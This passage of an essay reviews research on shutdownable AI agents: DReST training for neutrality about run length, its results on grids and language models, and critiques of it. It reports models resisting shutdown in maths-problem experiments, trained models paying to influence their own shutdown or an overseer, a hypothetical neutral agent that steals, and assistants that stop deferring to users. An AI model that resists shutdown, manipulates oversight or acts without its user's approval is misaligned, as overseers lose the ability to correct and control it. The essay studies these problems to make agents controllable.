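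Suppose λ is 0.8 and there are two lengths. After two long runs, the multiplier is 0.8 for a third long run and 1.25 for a short one. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the same length would have an average multiplier of 0.29, while one that tossed a coin each time would average about 1.10.

The agent must not see or remember its earlier choices of length, or it could follow a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random. But Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. An agent can meet both requirements if it remembers its choices within a task but not between training runs.

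### What the experiments found

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grids. In one grid, shutdown comes after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 within two moves, or use the button and reach one worth 4 within three.

Usefulness measures the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

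On new grids, agents trained with DReST scored 0.74 for usefulness under each of two standard algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.67 and 0.64. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and the ordinary agents scored zero. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, which is still some way from even. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting.

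The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training questions offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. One test used 500 questions of the same kind about new tasks. A second used 500 questions in which the model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. Doing so always raised the expected score, as in the paperclip example.

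| Result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Neutrality | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likelier answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The training questions never involved lotteries, so the fall in the last two rows means that the training generalised. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the training reduced how often the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

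### A gap, or trained randomising?

A model that chooses each length half the time has no preference between the lengths, by Thornley's definition. But random choice doesn't show whether the model has a gap in its preferences, is indifferent, or has a habit of answering one kind of question at random.

Exact indifference is the easiest to rule out, at least if the model prefers higher scores to lower ones. Near-perfect neutrality across 500 questions means the model split its choices almost evenly on nearly every one. For indifference to explain this, a model with a single utility scale for scores would have to be indifferent between a good short run and a good long run in every pairing, whatever the scores.

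The second test is evidence against the other explanation, that training only made the models more random, because that should have moved them towards a 50% chance of paying. Llama started below 50% and moved further away, and Qwen went from above 50% to well below it. In three control tests by Cullen and colleagues, the trained Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length, chose nearly evenly when it made no difference, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. This is roughly what neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid such options in general. That might still be useful for safety, but it would be a preference rather than a gap in its preferences.

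Neither model fully meets Thornley's condition, because a neutral agent never pays and both models sometimes do. A model that pays 30% of the time lacks a preference between paying and not paying, by the same definition that counts its choice of lengths as a success. Lowering the temperature until a model always gave its likelier answer would almost stop it from paying, but it would then choose the same length every time it saw the same question, and so would have a preference between lengths.

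For Thornley, only the behaviour matters. But his argument assumes that the agent both chooses randomly and refuses to give anything up to change the odds. An agent that only has a habit of choosing randomly might not refuse in unfamiliar situations. It would help to test the models on real tasks, with much larger differences in score and with "I can't rank them" as a possible answer.

### What does neutrality cost?

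Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. In one grid, a run lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long run offered 100 coins and the short run offered 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins.

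Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. That argument ignores that refusing to pay makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that maximised coins would prefer the longer run, and so might resist shutdown.

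Thornley's account of lotteries partly meets the objection, because a deployed agent wouldn't toss a coin between run lengths. But the agent can then lose more. Suppose the button raises the chance of the 100-coin run from 1% to 99%, and pressing it takes a little time that the agent could spend collecting coins. A neutral agent never presses it, and averages about 2 coins instead of nearly 99. People who want a longer run can extend it themselves, which is arguably how it should work, but that doesn't help when they don't know that more time would be worthwhile.

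Thornley's own example is more worrying. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, compared with 1% for honest work, and the agent will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft about $3. A neutral agent steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

He replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned with human wishes will sometimes choose badly, that this one at least lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss, after which it works honestly. The last point is the most useful, but it means that developers have to penalise each kind of misconduct directly, because the threat of shutdown won't deter the agent.

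The drawbacks of neutrality are limited in other ways. A neutral agent still invests. If it can earn $1 now or $3 later, it waits, because taking the $1 earns a total of $2 across a short and a long run, while waiting earns $0 in the short run and $3 in the long one. It can also take care to avoid accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A robot hit by a car hasn't received that signal, so the accident doesn't change the length of its run, and the robot has the usual reasons to avoid being hit.

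Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's wishes would usually comply. He also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

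These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. They are weaker evidence about an agent that understands the request but doesn't care about it, which is the kind Thornley has in mind. He presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case training fails to make agents want what people want or reliably dislike resisting shutdown. The proposal therefore makes sense only if neutrality is easier to instil than those attitudes. Thornley thinks it is, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared the alternatives.

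### Assistants that keep several utility functions

A different argument concerns gaps in the preferences of an AI system's user. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant whose objective is to maximise its user's utility, which it has to learn from the user's choices. The assistant can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to the user, who then approves the plan or switches the assistant off.

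Suppose first that the user has one utility function. The assistant thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 more than doing nothing or 6 less. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 5, because a user who makes no mistakes will approve the plan only if it is good. If the assistant is instead certain that the plan is worth 10, and the user wrongly rejects such plans 20% of the time, deferring is worth only 8, so the assistant acts without asking. An assistant that is certain what its user wants, and thinks the user makes mistakes, therefore has no reason to defer.

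Suppose the user has two utility functions that rank two options differently, and must choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the user weighs the two functions slightly differently each time. The resulting choices look very much like those of a person with one utility function who makes random errors. An assistant that is certain of the user's utility will then mistake the user's indecision for unreliability and stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the assistant must allow for incomplete preferences and keep several utility functions.

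The first half of this argument is convincing, and it gives developers a good reason to let people answer that they can't choose. But the assistant stopped deferring because it was certain. An assistant with a single utility function can still find it best to defer to a user who makes errors, if it is uncertain enough about that function. So the argument shows that forced choices make deferring look less valuable than it is, but it doesn't show that completeness must be abandoned.

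The proposed solution also guarantees less than it seems to. With a single utility function, an uncertain assistant and a user who makes no mistakes, deferring is at least as good as every alternative. With several functions, Benavoli and colleagues claim only that no alternative dominates deferring, meaning that none is better on every function. If the plan is better on one function and worse on another, acting at once isn't dominated either, so the assistant may go ahead without asking.

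Even the weaker guarantee can fail if the assistant averages over its uncertainty. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, the plan is equally likely to be worth

- 10 more on the first function and 2 less on the second, or
- 2 less on the first and 10 more on the second.

The user knows which is true, but can't rank the plan against doing nothing in either case. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the user then rejects the plan, so deferring gains nothing. Acting at once gains an average of 4 on each function, so it dominates deferring. Similarly, the consumer who trades fruit had no preference for either trade but preferred a coin toss between them. An assistant that keeps several utility functions needs a further rule, such as deferring whenever the functions might disagree.

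For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues propose using strict priorities rather than gaps in the assistant's preferences. The assistant would rank options first by whether they comply with the user's shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. Such preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity, because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying the instruction. When outcomes are uncertain, the assistant would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of complying. Benavoli and colleagues recognize that a rule against killing, if given the same priority, could stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.
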